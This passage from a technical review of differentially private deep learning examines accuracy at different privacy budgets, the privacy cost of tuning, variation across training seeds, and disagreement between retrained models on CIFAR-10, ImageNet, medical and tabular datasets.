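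A better optimiser can shift some accuracy from common to rare classes, but very rare classes remain almost unlearned. Tang and colleagues tested the optimisers on 8,192 artificial examples in 255 classes, with σ = 10 and C = 1. Plain private gradient descent fitted all 1,024 training examples in the most common class but none in the classes with 128 examples each. Private Adam fitted 93% of the most common class and 36% of the 128-example classes, while DP-AdamBC fitted 87.5% and 47%. In classes with 8 examples each, DP-AdamBC fitted only 9.5%, and the others did worse.

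### Two outcomes of heavy noise

Xu and Chen found in simulations that as noise increases, a model's loss rises gradually but its accuracy can fall suddenly. When the model retains only the base rate, repeated runs can look almost identical or very different.

In the logistic regression example, the intercept settles at −5.1. If the model has learned nothing else, and the noise in its weights makes the margin of a typical input vary between runs with standard deviation v, the probability of a "yes" is Φ(−5.1/v).

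With v = 1, a "yes" occurs about twice in ten million cases. Every run therefore effectively always predicts "no", with an accuracy of 97%, and the spread between runs is practically zero. The noise has destroyed all the useful information, but it is too weak to move predictions away from the majority class.

With v = 5, the probability of a "yes" is about 15%, and the disagreement is 0.52. The noise now determines where the decision boundary falls. If the inputs are varied, each run answers "yes" to a different, essentially arbitrary part of the population, and average accuracy falls to about 82%. If the inputs are very similar, a run tends to give them all the same answer, so accuracy is near 97% in most runs and near 3% in the others. Balanced accuracy is 50% in both kinds of run, so it does not show this variation.

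A lower learning rate reduces v, which moves training from the random boundary towards the constant predictor. Someone who tunes the learning rate for plain accuracy will therefore tend to choose the constant predictor.

In *Private Speech Classification without Collapse*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 20,000 voice recordings with three speaker labels, some more common than others. At σ = 3 and a stated ε of 0.12, every run gave every recording the same label. Balanced accuracy was therefore 33.3%, the score for a constant prediction with three classes, and there was no spread between runs. At σ = 1 and ε = 0.50, balanced accuracy averaged 39.6% with a spread of 5.3 percentage points, though about 93% of the answers were still the same label. The less private model was more accurate, but its results varied more because some runs had learned more about the rarer labels than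 others.

These models collapsed even though they used class weights, applied before clipping. The weights also make the stated ε values nominal. Wen and colleagues calculate the weights from the label counts in each batch, so adding one recording can change the clipped gradients of others, and standard privacy accounting does not allow for that.

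## Experiments on accuracy at different privacy budgets

Most measurements of how much accuracy is lost to privacy use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, split equally among ten classes, so no class is rare and a constant predictor scores only 10%. Training from random weights with DP-SGD reaches roughly 55% to 60% at ε = 1 and about 80% at ε = 8, while the same kind of network exceeds 95% without privacy. Starting from a network pretrained on public images nearly closes this gap, for reasons that have little to do with DP-SGD itself.

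### CIFAR-10 from scratch

De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, trained standard image networks with 16 and 40 layers. Many researchers had expected the noise to overwhelm networks of this size. The table gives median accuracies over five runs, next to Tramèr and Boneh's earlier results with handcrafted image features.

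| ε | Handcrafted features | 16 layers | 40 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 56.8% | 56.4% |
| 2 | 67.2% | 64.9% | 65.9% |
| 3 | 69.3% | 69.2% | 70.7% |
| 4 | – | 71.9% | 73.5% |
| 6 | – | 77.0% | 78.8% |
| 8 | – | 79.5% | 81.4% |

The best earlier result near ε = 8 was 71.7%. At ε = 1 and 2, the model with handcrafted features was still more accurate. It reaches only about 71% without privacy, so it loses less than two percentage points at ε = 3. The 40-layer network loses about 25 points at the same budget but is still the more accurate of the two. A small loss can simply reflect low accuracy without privacy.

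Most of the improvement came from changes to the network and the training procedure. De and colleagues added them one at a time at ε = 8 and measured accuracy on 5,000 held-out images.

| Change, added to those above | Held-out accuracy | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40-layer network, batch of 256 | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| Group normalisation | 66.3% | 67.9% |
| Batch of 4,096 | 70.0% | 73.4% |
| Weight standardisation | 71.2% | 74.7% |
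| 16 altered copies of each image | 78.4% | 79.4% |
| Averaging the weights over time | 79.7% | 81.5% |

Ordinary image networks rescale their internal signals using statistics of the whole batch. One image can then affect the gradients of the others, which breaks the limit on each image's influence. Group normalisation avoids this by using statistics from each image alone. Weight standardisation rescales the weights of each filter. Each image is also copied as random crops and mirror images. DP-SGD averages the copies' gradients before clipping, so each original image still contributes one gradient no longer than C. Averaging the weights is post-processing, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

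The final network classifies only 81.5% of its training images correctly, so the problem is underfitting. Dropout and weight decay, two standard remedies for overfitting, made the results worse.

Bao and Bindschaedler repeated the 16-layer experiment in different software and extended it to much smaller budgets. They used three runs per setting, a batch of 4,096, C = 1 and 200 passes over the data. The last column shows results with an added technique that also blends altered copies of the same image.

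| ε | Baseline | With the 2022 improvements | With blended copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32.2% | 32.4% | 32.6% |
| 0.5 | 47.0% | 49.0% | 49.1% |
| 1 | 52.8% | 56.1% | 57.2% |
| 8 | 71.7% | 77.8% | 78.5% |

The 2022 improvements raise accuracy by 6.1 points at ε = 8, 3.3 points at ε = 1 and 0.2 points at ε = 0.1, where results vary by more than a point between runs. The gain probably shrinks because averaging over copies mainly reduces the randomness that comes from the data, which matters little once the privacy noise is much larger.

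The ranking of methods also changes with ε. In the same reproduction, a small network trained on handcrafted features was more accurate than the improved 16-layer network at ε = 1 (60.9% against 56.8%), tied with it at ε = 4, and was less accurate at ε = 8 (72.4% against 78.7%).

### Separating noise from clipping

DP-SGD could lose accuracy because of the noise, the clipping or the limit the privacy budget places on the number of steps. The baseline column above comes close to isolating the effect of the noise, because the clipping threshold, batch size and number of steps are the same in every row and only σ changes. Between ε = 8 and ε = 0.1, σ grows by a factor of roughly 50 and accuracy falls from 71.7% to 32.2%. Every row uses clipping, so the comparison cannot show how much accuracy is lost to it.

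Changing the clipping threshold C while holding the noise multiplier σ fixed also changes the length of each step unless the learning rate is adjusted, which makes results such as Bu and colleagues' ImageNet sweep hard to interpret. De and colleagues point to earlier work in which a wide range of small thresholds gave nearly the best accuracy once the learning rate was rescaled. Small thresholds add bias but reduce noise, so De and colleagues suggest that reducing noise may matter more than reducing bias. The evidence comes from benchmarks with mostly balanced classes, so this may not hold when some classes are rare.

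Clipping without noise isolates the effect of limiting each example's influence. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, tested it as a defence against sabotaged training data. They trained a linear classifier to tell dresses from coats and added mislabelled images, up to 40% of the size of the clean dataset. The mislabelled images lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 2.8%, and clipping at C = 4 reduced the drop to 1.1%. Adding noise made the drop larger again. Clipping did not help against a more sophisticated attack, and at C = 2 the drop grew from 17.8% to 21.7%.

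These figures measure resistance to bad data, not accuracy on clean data. They show that shortening long gradients can be useful when those gradients come from mistakes. But clipping shortens a long gradient whether it comes from a mislabelled coat or a correctly labelled example of a rare class.

*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* compares the accuracy of ordinary training, which uses neither clipping nor noise, with that of DP-SGD, which uses both. Ertan and van Dijk set σ at their theoretical threshold. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy after 25 epochs with shuffled batches.

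| Batch size | σ | Noise-batch ratio | Ordinary training | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 0.0023 | 82.2% | 43.4% |
| 512 | 0.33 | 0.0006 | 79.5% | 61.9% |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 0.0001 | 54.5% | 48.3% |

The accuracy loss shrinks from 39 points to 18 and then 6 as the noise-batch ratio falls, even though σ rises. The comparison probably overstates the unavoidable loss, because Ertan and van Dijk chose the learning rate and other settings for noise-free training, and private training usually needs a lower learning rate. In a test on news articles, private training reduced the accuracy of a language model with 136 million weights from 90.7% to 53.9% after 10 epochs, but only from 91.4% to 82.6% after 25. This difference suggests that training was unstable under those settings.

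None of these runs offers meaningful privacy, and at a batch size of 128, accuracy after 10 epochs had already halved, from 80.1% to 40.4%. The middle row can be compared with Bao and Bindschaedler's baseline at ε = 8 because both take about 2,400 steps and have a noise-batch ratio of 0.0006 (the baseline uses a σ of roughly 2.5 at a batch size of 4,096). The baseline reached 71.7% with a different network and better-suited settings, but its stronger guarantee required eight times as many passes over the data.

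### Starting from public data

Bao and Bindschaedler fine-tuned a pretrained network on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD at ε = 1 and reached an average accuracy of 97.8% over 500 runs, compared with 98.3% without privacy. De and colleagues had shown similar gains in accuracy on several datasets.

| Private dataset | Starting point | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random weights | 56.4% | 81.4% |
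| CIFAR-10 | Pretrained on ImageNet | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Pretrained on ImageNet | 70.3% | 81.8% |
| ImageNet | Random weights | – | 32.4% |
| ImageNet | Pretrained on 4 billion Google images | 84.4% | 86.7% |

Pretraining helps because the network learns to turn images into useful features before it sees any private data. DP-SGD then has to learn only how those features map to the new labels, which takes fewer steps and can involve far fewer weights. A linear classifier for ten classes on 512 features has 5,130 weights. At the same noise per weight, its noise vector is about one fourteenth as long as that of a model with a million weights. Images of the same class also have similar features, so their gradients agree more and the signal accumulates faster.

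Reducing the number of trained weights matters most when each class has few examples. On Caltech 256, which has 256 object classes, Bao and Bindschaedler obtained 80.7% accuracy by privately training only the last layer of a pretrained network, and 30.6% by privately training the whole network. Accuracy without privacy was 95.6%. On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per class, training the whole network gave slightly higher accuracy than training the last layer.

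ImageNet is harder without this help. Its roughly 1.27 million training images are spread over 1,000 classes, so each class has about a quarter as many as in CIFAR-10. The 32.4% at ε = 8 was a large improvement on the previous best, 6.9% at the weaker guarantee of ε = 13.2. Sander and colleagues later raised the accuracy at ε = 8 to 39.2%. The pretrained network reached 83.8% at ε = 0.5 and 88.5% without privacy.

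The privacy guarantees in these results cover only the fine-tuning data, so a person whose photograph is in the pretraining set gets no protection, however small ε is. Bao and Bindschaedler argue that the assumption that pretraining data are harmless becomes more dubious as the public and private datasets become more alike, which is also when pretraining helps most. They cite a position paper by Tramèr and colleagues that raises the same concern about web data. People post things about others without permission, and information that was public in one place may cause harm when a model repeats it in another. The four billion images used in pretraining for the best ImageNet result are an internal Google collection, so outsiders cannot check what they contain.

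Pretraining on images with no people in them avoids much of this objection. One method pretrains on patterns generated by random processes and reached 72.5% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 in Bao and Bindschaedler's reproduction. Pretraining on satellite photographs gave 70.8%. Training from random weights gives about 56%, and a large network pretrained on everyday photographs reaches 98%.

Another method adds public information by blending private images with synthetic ones from a text-to-image model. On photographs of 37 breeds of cats and dogs, it raised a pretrained network's accuracy from 72.2% to 83.2% at ε = 1, and from 88.2% to 89.4% at ε = 8. Unlike the training improvements on CIFAR-10, it helped most at the smallest budget tested, presumably because the synthetic images add information that the noise does not affect. The text-to-image model had its own training data, so this method again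 raises the question of whose images count as public.

### Which improvements hold up

Bao and Bindschaedler tested 11 techniques whose inventors had claimed state-of-the-art results. They obtained results consistent with all 11 papers in the original settings. When they changed the dataset, the network or the budget, seven delivered the claimed improvements:

- larger batches with a higher σ
- a different order of layers inside the network
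- averaging gradients over altered copies of an image
- blending those copies
- handcrafted features
- pretraining on images from random processes
- fine-tuning only a small part of a pretrained network

The count is slightly high. Bao and Bindschaedler developed the blending method themselves. Fine-tuning a small part of the network did not beat training only the last layer on three datasets that the method's inventors had not used. Layer order matters at every budget, and the best order beat the worst by seven to eight points at both ε = 0.1 and ε = 8. But the best order beat the baseline's order by only 0.4 points at ε = 0.1, less than the variation between runs, so at small budgets the benefit comes from avoiding a bad order.

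Two of the four that fell short concern clipping. Automatic clipping matched ordinary clipping to within 0.1 points on two simple image datasets, though its main purpose was to avoid a search over C. A faster way of computing clipped gradients did no better than the standard method on one pretrained network and did worse on another, reaching 95.1% against the standard method's 97.3%. Adding a normalisation layer raised accuracy by about one point over the baseline but lowered it by one when combined with the best layer order. Fine-tuning the first and last layers worked about as well as fine-tuning the last layer alone.

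Bao and Bindschaedler set a record of 97.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 by accident, while testing the faster clipping method. They used a strong pretrained network and some tuning, and argue that the result is not a meaningful advance. Because margins between competing methods are often small, they recommend statistical tests on paired runs. Reliable improvements can also be slow to train. In their measurements, averaging over copies made an epoch take 94 times as long as with ordinary SGD.

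### The privacy cost of tuning

Every accuracy above depends on choices such as the learning rate, which researchers usually make by training many models on the private data. De and colleagues tuned the learning rate and σ separately for each ε on 5,000 images held out from the CIFAR-10 training set, then retrained on all 50,000. They state that they do not count the privacy loss from this search. The chosen settings carry some information about the images used for the trial runs and about the held-out images, which are also private.

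A rough calculation shows how much privacy loss the reported ε could leave out. Suppose a trainer tries 25 settings, each with a guarantee of ε = 1, and keeps the best model. For an attacker who sees all 25 models, the runs together are like one run with 25 times as many steps. By the scaling rule, that multiplies ε by five, and the term the rule neglects adds a little more. Releasing only the best model leaks less, so this is an upper limit, but the trainer can't claim ε = 1 without further argument. Papernot and Steinke have developed theoretical tools that give a valid ε for this kind of selection. Bao and Bindschaedler expect that properly counting the privacy loss from tuning would lower the reported accuracies.

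Tuning on a public dataset uses no privacy budget, but it works only if a similar dataset exists and the best settings carry over to the private data. The small-batch runs that Sander and colleagues used for tuning save computation but not privacy budget. Methods with fewer settings to search, such as automatic clipping, have an advantage that accuracy tables do not show when they leave out the privacy budget used for tuning.

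### Results from 2026 and what they protect

*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, July 2026) reports 83.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when training from scratch at ε = 1 and 88.6% at ε = 8, compared with 92.4% without privacy. Its guarantee covers the images but treats the labels as public. For a medical dataset, it would aim to hide a patient's scan but not the diagnosis, so it is weaker than DP-SGD's guarantee at the same ε, which covers both.

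The method adds randomness to the network's outputs, whereas DP-SGD adds it to the gradients. For each training image, the network produces ten class probabilities. The method replaces them with a random set drawn from a distribution that depends on the originals, then computes the loss from the random set and the true label. It computes gradients in the usual way, without clipping them or adding noise.

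The privacy proof appears to have a gap at this last stage. It treats the gradient computation as post-processing of the randomised probabilities, but the gradients also depend directly on the image. In a linear classifier, for example, the gradient for each class's weights is the image multiplied by a single number. The randomness changes only that number, so an attacker who saw the update from a batch of one could recover the image except for its overall brightness. Larger batches mix the images but don't limit how much any one image contributes. Unless another argument fills the gap, the stated ε values should not be compared with those of DP-SGD.

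Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, question whether progress on CIFAR-10 carries over to data that people would want to protect. They tested DP-SGD, with its usual guarantee for each image and its labels, on chest X-rays from CheXpert and retinal photographs from EyePACS. Pretrained networks of the kind that reach 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 had an AUC of about 0.79 on the X-rays and 0.70 on the retinal photographs.

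Accuracy over ten classes and AUC are different scales, so the size of that drop means little. Comparisons within one dataset are more informative. On the retina images, the best pretrained network had an AUC of 0.81 at ε = 8 and 0.84 without privacy, while the best published non-private result is 0.95. Most of the shortfall at ε = 8 therefore comes from the network and the pretraining data. At ε = 1 the same network's AUC was 0.69, so privacy noise caused a large part of the shortfall.

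Mokhtari and colleagues also applied the 2022 improvements in the original order, at ε = 3. Normalisation helped a small network on handcrafted features on all three datasets. Accuracy rose by 13 points on CIFAR-10, and AUC rose by 0.09 on the retina images and 0.02 on the X-rays. The later steps added about 0.01 of AUC on the X-rays and almost nothing on the retina images. Larger batches did not help on the retina images, probably because that dataset, EyePACS, has only 35,126 training images, so a larger batch leaves too few steps when the number of epochs is fixed.

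Public pretraining helps less on medical images. A large network trained on captioned web images recognises CIFAR-10 classes almost perfectly without training on any CIFAR-10 images. Mokhtari and colleagues report 99.75% accuracy, but this is probably an AUC, since their tables pair similar values with others near 94%. The same network had an AUC of 0.59 on the X-rays and 0.51 on the retinas, close to guessing. High private accuracy on CIFAR-10 after pretraining on web images may therefore reflect how well the web already covers CIFAR-10, and a hospital with unusual images should expect lower accuracy.

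The reported ε also applies to each X-ray rather than each patient, and CheXpert's 224,316 X-rays come from 64,540 patients. At a reported ε of 1, a patient with four X-rays in the training data has a worst-case guarantee of ε = 4.

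## Experiments that repeat the same training many times

Most accuracies in the benchmark experiments are averages of three or five runs, too few to measure how much the result varies. Bao and Bindschaedler therefore trained the same models 500 times at each privacy budget. Each run used a different random seed, the number from which a computer generates all its random draws, so the initial weights, batches and privacy noise changed while the data stayed the same. Kulynych and colleagues retrained some models 5,000 times to measure how often the prediction for the same person changes.

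### The spread in accuracy over 500 seeds

Bao and Bindschaedler trained the 16-layer network from random weights on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST. They also fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-10. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Training | ε | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Best run minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | No privacy | 77.56% | 0.68 | 3.61 |
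| | 8 | 66.56% | 0.93 | 4.49 |
| | 4 | 60.20% | 0.93 | 5.57 |
| | 1 | 42.45% | 0.81 | 5.49 |
| MNIST, from scratch | No privacy | 99.17% | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| | 8 | 98.51% | 0.28 | 1.84 |
| | 4 | 98.27% | 0.28 | 2.07 |
| | 1 | 96.80% | 0.20 | 1.65 |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuning | No privacy | 98.32% | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| | 8 | 98.01% | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| | 4 | 98.00% | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| | 1 | 97.83% | 0.09 | 0.61 |
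| | 0.5 | 96.15% | 0.23 | 1.22 |

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a standard deviation of 0.93 points is 93 images and one of 0.02 points is two images.

Private training varied more than ordinary training in every comparison. For CIFAR-10 from scratch, the standard deviation rose by about 20% to 40%. In fine-tuning it rose by a factor of 2.5 to 11.5, but from a very small value. The from-scratch comparison is imperfect because the ordinary network reached only 77.56% accuracy, and this kind of network can exceed 95%. A fully trained ordinary network may well vary less, in which case the difference measured over the 500 runs is smaller than the variation DP-SGD really adds.

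Bao and Bindschaedler also write that they observe "higher variability at lower privacy budgets". Their figures support this only for fine-tuning, where the standard deviation rises at every step from ε = 8 to ε = 0.5. For models trained from scratch, it is lower at ε = 1 than at ε = 4 or 8 on both datasets. The drop from 0.93 to 0.81 on CIFAR-10 is unlikely to be chance, since a standard deviation estimated from 500 runs is accurate to within about 3%. Low accuracy doesn't explain the pattern either, because the MNIST average at ε = 1 is still 96.80%. The cause remains unclear. The quadratic model predicts a growing spread in the weights and the loss, but accuracy doesn't follow either closely, so theory doesn't require the spread in accuracy to rise steadily.

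The gap between the best and worst accuracy is a poor measure of variation between runs, since it depends on only two of the 500 runs. For models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the gap is almost the same at ε = 1 and ε = 4.

### Three runs at ε = 0.1

The smallest budget in the 500-seed study is ε = 1 for training from scratch. For smaller budgets, Bao and Bindschaedler ran six variants of the 16-layer network three times each. Four variants changed the order of the layers, and two used the methods that average over altered copies of an image. At ε = 0.1, the standard deviations of the six variants ranged from 0.85 to 1.24 points and averaged about 1.1. At ε = 1, the average was between 0.4 and 0.5. This suggests that very strong privacy widens the spread between runs.

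This evidence is weak, however. With only three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the calculated one. One variant showed the opposite trend, with a standard deviation of 1.60 points at ε = 8 and 0.85 at ε = 0.1. The paper also gives two standard deviations, 0.22 and 0.52, for what appears to be the same baseline at ε = 1, with the same average accuracy. The three-run baseline reached 71.68% accuracy at ε = 8, against 66.56% in the 500-seed study, so the two sets of runs used different settings and their spreads are not directly comparable.

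### Picking lucky seeds

When results vary widely between runs, a researcher can make a useless method look good by reporting only its best runs. Bao and Bindschaedler call this "seed hacking" and simulated it with their 500 fine-tuning runs on CIFAR-10. For each privacy budget, they drew ten runs at random and kept the best three as the results of a supposed new method. For the baseline, they drew three runs at random from the same 500. Both sets came from identical training, so any apparent improvement from the new method was false.

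They judged each comparison in two ways. The first is a common rule of thumb: the new method wins if its average minus its standard deviation is higher than the baseline's average plus its standard deviation. The second is a paired t-test, which pairs up the runs of the two methods and calculates

t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √n)

where n is the number of pairs. With three pairs, t has to exceed about 4.3 for the result to count as significant at the 5% level. The table gives the number of false wins in 1,000 simulated comparisons.

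| ε | Rule of thumb | Paired t-test |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 345 | 141 |
| 8 | 357 | 153 |
| 4 | 382 | 174 |
| 1 | 397 | 186 |
| 0.5 | 402 | 191 |

Without cherry-picking, about 50 in 1,000 t-tests would be significant. The t-test therefore reduces the damage from cherry-picking but does not eliminate it, and no test can if the researcher hides the other seven runs.

Bao and Bindschaedler emphasise that the numbers are higher for private training. The difference is real but small at ε = 0.5, and at ε = 8 it is within the simulation's sampling error of about 15 wins either way. It is small because both tests measure a gain against the spread between runs, and keeping the best three of ten runs gains about one standard deviation on average, whatever the standard deviation is. Privacy mostly affects the size of the fake improvement. For fine-tuning, one standard deviation is 0.02 points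 without privacy and 0.23 points at ε = 0.5. For training from scratch on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, it is nearly a full point, as large as some published improvements.

### How many runs a comparison needs

To decide how many runs are enough, Bao and Bindschaedler use the effect size d, the difference between two methods' average accuracies divided by their typical standard deviation. Detecting a real difference 80% of the time at the 5% level takes roughly

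n ≈ 16/d²

runs of each method. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. Combining the rule with the standard deviations from the 500-seed study gives these figures for CIFAR-10:

| Training | Standard deviation | Difference of 1 point | 0.5 points | 0.25 points | 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, no privacy | 0.68 | 7 | 30 | 118 | 740 |
| From scratch, ε = 8 | 0.93 | 14 | 55 | 221 | 1,384 |
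| Fine-tuning, ε = 0.5 | 0.23 | A few | A few | 14 | 85 |
| Fine-tuning, ε = 1 | 0.09 | A few | A few | A few | 13 |

When the rule gives a number below about ten runs, that number is too low, because a standard deviation estimated from so few runs is unreliable.

Three runs are enough to settle some comparisons. At ε = 1, the small network on handcrafted features beat the improved 16-layer network by about four points, with an effect size of 9.8. At ε = 4 it led by only 0.29 points, with an effect size of 0.86 and a t-test p-value of 0.24, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. By the rule, settling that comparison would take about 22 runs, and confirming the best layer order's 0.4-point lead at ε = 0.1 would take about 130. DP-SGD is many times slower than ordinary training, so few researchers can do that many runs, and small differences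 between private methods usually stay unresolved.

A paired test needs fewer runs when the two scores in each pair rise and fall together. This happens when the researcher tries both methods on the same dataset or network for each pair, since a hard dataset lowers both scores. Testing a method on many datasets can therefore be a better use of computing time than repeating it on one.

### Why the seed has to stay random

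In private training, keeping the best of several seeds and publishing a fixed seed both break the privacy guarantee. In ordinary machine learning, keeping the best seed can seem reasonable because only the released model matters, and a published seed makes a result easy to reproduce. In private training, an attacker who knows the seed can regenerate the noise and subtract it.

Choosing among seeds by their results is also harmful because the choice depends on the private data. Suppose that models trained without a certain record misclassify it in 50% of runs, and models trained with it do so in 35%, a difference well within what ε = 0.5 allows. If the trainer runs the training ten times and keeps a model that classifies this record correctly, if there is one, the released model misclassifies the record only if all ten do, with probability 0.35¹⁰, or about 0.003%. If the record is absent from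 the data, the trainer has no reason to check it, and the probability stays at 50%. The two probabilities differ by a factor of about 18,000, which corresponds to ε ≈ 9.8.

Choosing a model by its average accuracy over thousands of records reduces each record's influence on the choice, but the original ε no longer holds as a worst-case guarantee. Kulynych and colleagues make the same point about discarding private models that miss an accuracy target. Such selection needs its own privacy analysis, as does tuning the learning rate.

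Some researchers have asked whether a secret seed could provide privacy without added noise. Hyland and Tople (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained ordinary models on four datasets, varying either the seed or one training example. Changing the seed almost always moved the final weights further than changing an example did, because with a new seed nearly every batch contains different examples. They treated the variation between seeds as Gaussian noise and calculated the ε it would imply. The values ranged from 3.95 to 23.10 for logistic regression and were above 40 for neural networks.

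These figures are estimates rather than guarantees, because Hyland and Tople derived them from particular datasets, assumed that the variation is normally distributed, and used a formula that is valid only for ε below 1. They treat larger values as a way to compare the effect of one example with the effect of the seed. Run-to-run variance in ordinary training can hide some information about individuals, but for neural networks it hides very little by this measure.

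### Retraining the same model 5,000 times

Accuracy does not capture much of the variation between training runs that matters to the people the predictions affect. Kulynych and colleagues measured this variation directly by training 5,000 models for each combination of dataset and privacy budget, using exactly the same data and changing only the privacy noise. For each person in the test set, they converted the share of models that predicted "yes" into a disagreement score, which is 0 when all models agree and 1 when they split evenly.

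Four of their datasets are tables of records about people: credit card applications, women's choice of contraception in Indonesia, breast tumours found by mammography, and skin diseases. Each has between 358 and 1,473 records, three quarters of which were used for training. The models were logistic regressions trained with objective perturbation, which, unlike DP-SGD, adds a random term to the loss function once and then trains normally. For DP-SGD, Kulynych and colleagues trained 50 neural networks per privacy budget on CIFAR-10, using the handcrafted features of Tramèr and Boneh.

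| Dataset | ε | Mean AUC | Standard deviation of AUC | Mean disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 2.5 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Contraception | 2.5 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Mammography | 2.5 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Dermatology | 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.96 |

On all four datasets, a smaller ε lowered the average AUC, widened the spread of AUCs and increased disagreement between runs. At ε = 0.5, the credit models are close to useless, with an average AUC of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.16. If the AUCs are normally distributed, more than two in five of these models rank applicants worse than chance.

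The mammography models are much better on average, but some of their individual predictions are still nearly random. One patient, aged 56, had a malignant tumour. At ε = 2.5, disagreement for this patient was about 0.55, meaning roughly 84% of the models correctly predicted a malignant tumour. At ε = 0.5, only 58% did. A hospital that trained one model at ε = 0.5 would have had about a 42% chance of getting a wrong prediction for this patient, and nothing in the model's output would have revealed this.

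Disagreement also differed by age in the contraception data. At weaker privacy levels, predictions for women aged 16 to 30 depended more on the noise than predictions for women aged 30 to 40. At ε = 0.5 the two groups were more alike, but only because disagreement was high for everyone.

For the CIFAR-10 networks, by contrast, the standard deviation of accuracy stayed at about 0.3 points when ε was lowered from 5.59 to 2.22. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 65.4%, and mean disagreement nearly doubled, from 0.06 to 0.11. Someone who looked only at the spread in accuracy would have missed that the runs had become less consistent.

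Those disagreement values look small because Kulynych and colleagues treated each network as ten yes-or-no classifiers, one per class, and averaged the results. Most images plainly don't belong to most classes, and those easy "no" answers lower the average. If each network assigns every image to exactly one class, two networks that choose different classes for an image disagree on two of the ten answers. A mean of 0.11 then implies that two runs label more than a quarter of the images differently, and a mean of 0.06 implies about 15%.

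### How many retrainings an audit needs

Estimates of disagreement from a limited number of runs have some error. Kulynych and colleagues prove that with 5,000 runs, the estimate for one person is within 0.08 of the true value with 95% probability. The number of runs needed to keep the same error bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of people estimated at once. For 1,000 people, 5,000 runs give a bound of about 0.13, and a bound of 0.08 would take about three times as many runs.

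For the 50 CIFAR-10 networks, the same bound is about 0.95, which is almost uninformative. The bound is pessimistic, and the typical error is closer to 0.14 for an image whose disagreement is well away from 0 and 1. The figures for single images are rough, but averages over thousands of images are more reliable.

An audit also weakens privacy, because each retrained model reveals more about the data. By the scaling rule, the total ε against an attacker who saw all 50 networks would be at least seven times that of one network. Keeping the models secret and publishing only the disagreement values leaks less, but those values still depend on the private data. Refusing to answer when disagreement is high also reveals something about the data. Kulynych and colleagues regard measuring or reporting disagreement privately as an open problem. They recommend that trainers audit for disagreement before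 deploying a model, at least across large groups.

### Randomness or lost accuracy

Stronger privacy makes models both less accurate and less consistent, but the lost accuracy does not seem to fully explain the disagreement. In an experiment on simulated data, Kulynych and colleagues measured each model's accuracy on 20,000 test points and compared only models above a given accuracy. Models of similar accuracy still disagreed more at smaller ε. Without privacy, there is a single best model for these data and no disagreement, so the noise has an effect apart from lowering accuracy. Better training algorithms may therefore not solve the problem.

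The test shows that randomness contributes directly to disagreement, but not how much of the disagreement in real datasets it explains. It also used objective perturbation on a very simple problem. The CIFAR-10 results don't isolate the direct effect of randomness in DP-SGD, because accuracy and ε changed together.

Some people argue that disagreement between models can be good. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman worry that if all lenders used models that gave identical answers, an applicant rejected by one lender would be rejected by all of them. Models that disagree give the applicant another chance. Kulynych and colleagues reply that this argument doesn't carry over to medicine, where a patient with a tumour wants every model to find it.

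Another argument, that choosing at random among equally qualified candidates is fairer than choosing alphabetically, does not apply to private training. Private training uses randomness only once, while fitting the model, and then applies the same fixed model to everyone, so the resulting rule is as arbitrary to a candidate as alphabetical order.

### Averaging the weights

Shen, De and colleagues, in *Simple improvements for better measuring private model disparities*, found that a private model's predictions change between epochs as well as between runs, and that private models tend to name some classes too often and others too rarely. The final model therefore depends partly on where the last noise draws happened to leave the weights. An exponential moving average (EMA) reduces this dependence. After each step, the trainer updates a second copy of the weights:

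average = β × old average + (1 − β) × current weights

with β slightly below 1, and releases the average at the end, at no cost in privacy. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, rank it fourth among the four changes that most improve private accuracy, after ensuring that signals pass well through a network without batch normalisation, using large batches and tuning σ.

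If successive values were independent, averaging would multiply their variance by (1 − β)/(1 + β). *DP-FedSOFIM* (2026), which averages noisy gradients in federated learning, gives this factor for the privacy noise. At β = 0.9 the variance is 19 times smaller. Weights benefit less, because each step starts from where the previous one ended and neighbouring values are similar. In the one-weight quadratic model, with learning rate η and curvature h, the factor becomes

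(1 − β)/(1 + β) × (1 + aβ)/(1 − aβ), where a = 1 − ηh

At η = 0.1, the share of the variance that remains after averaging is:

| β | Steep direction (h = 1) | Flat direction (h = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 50% |

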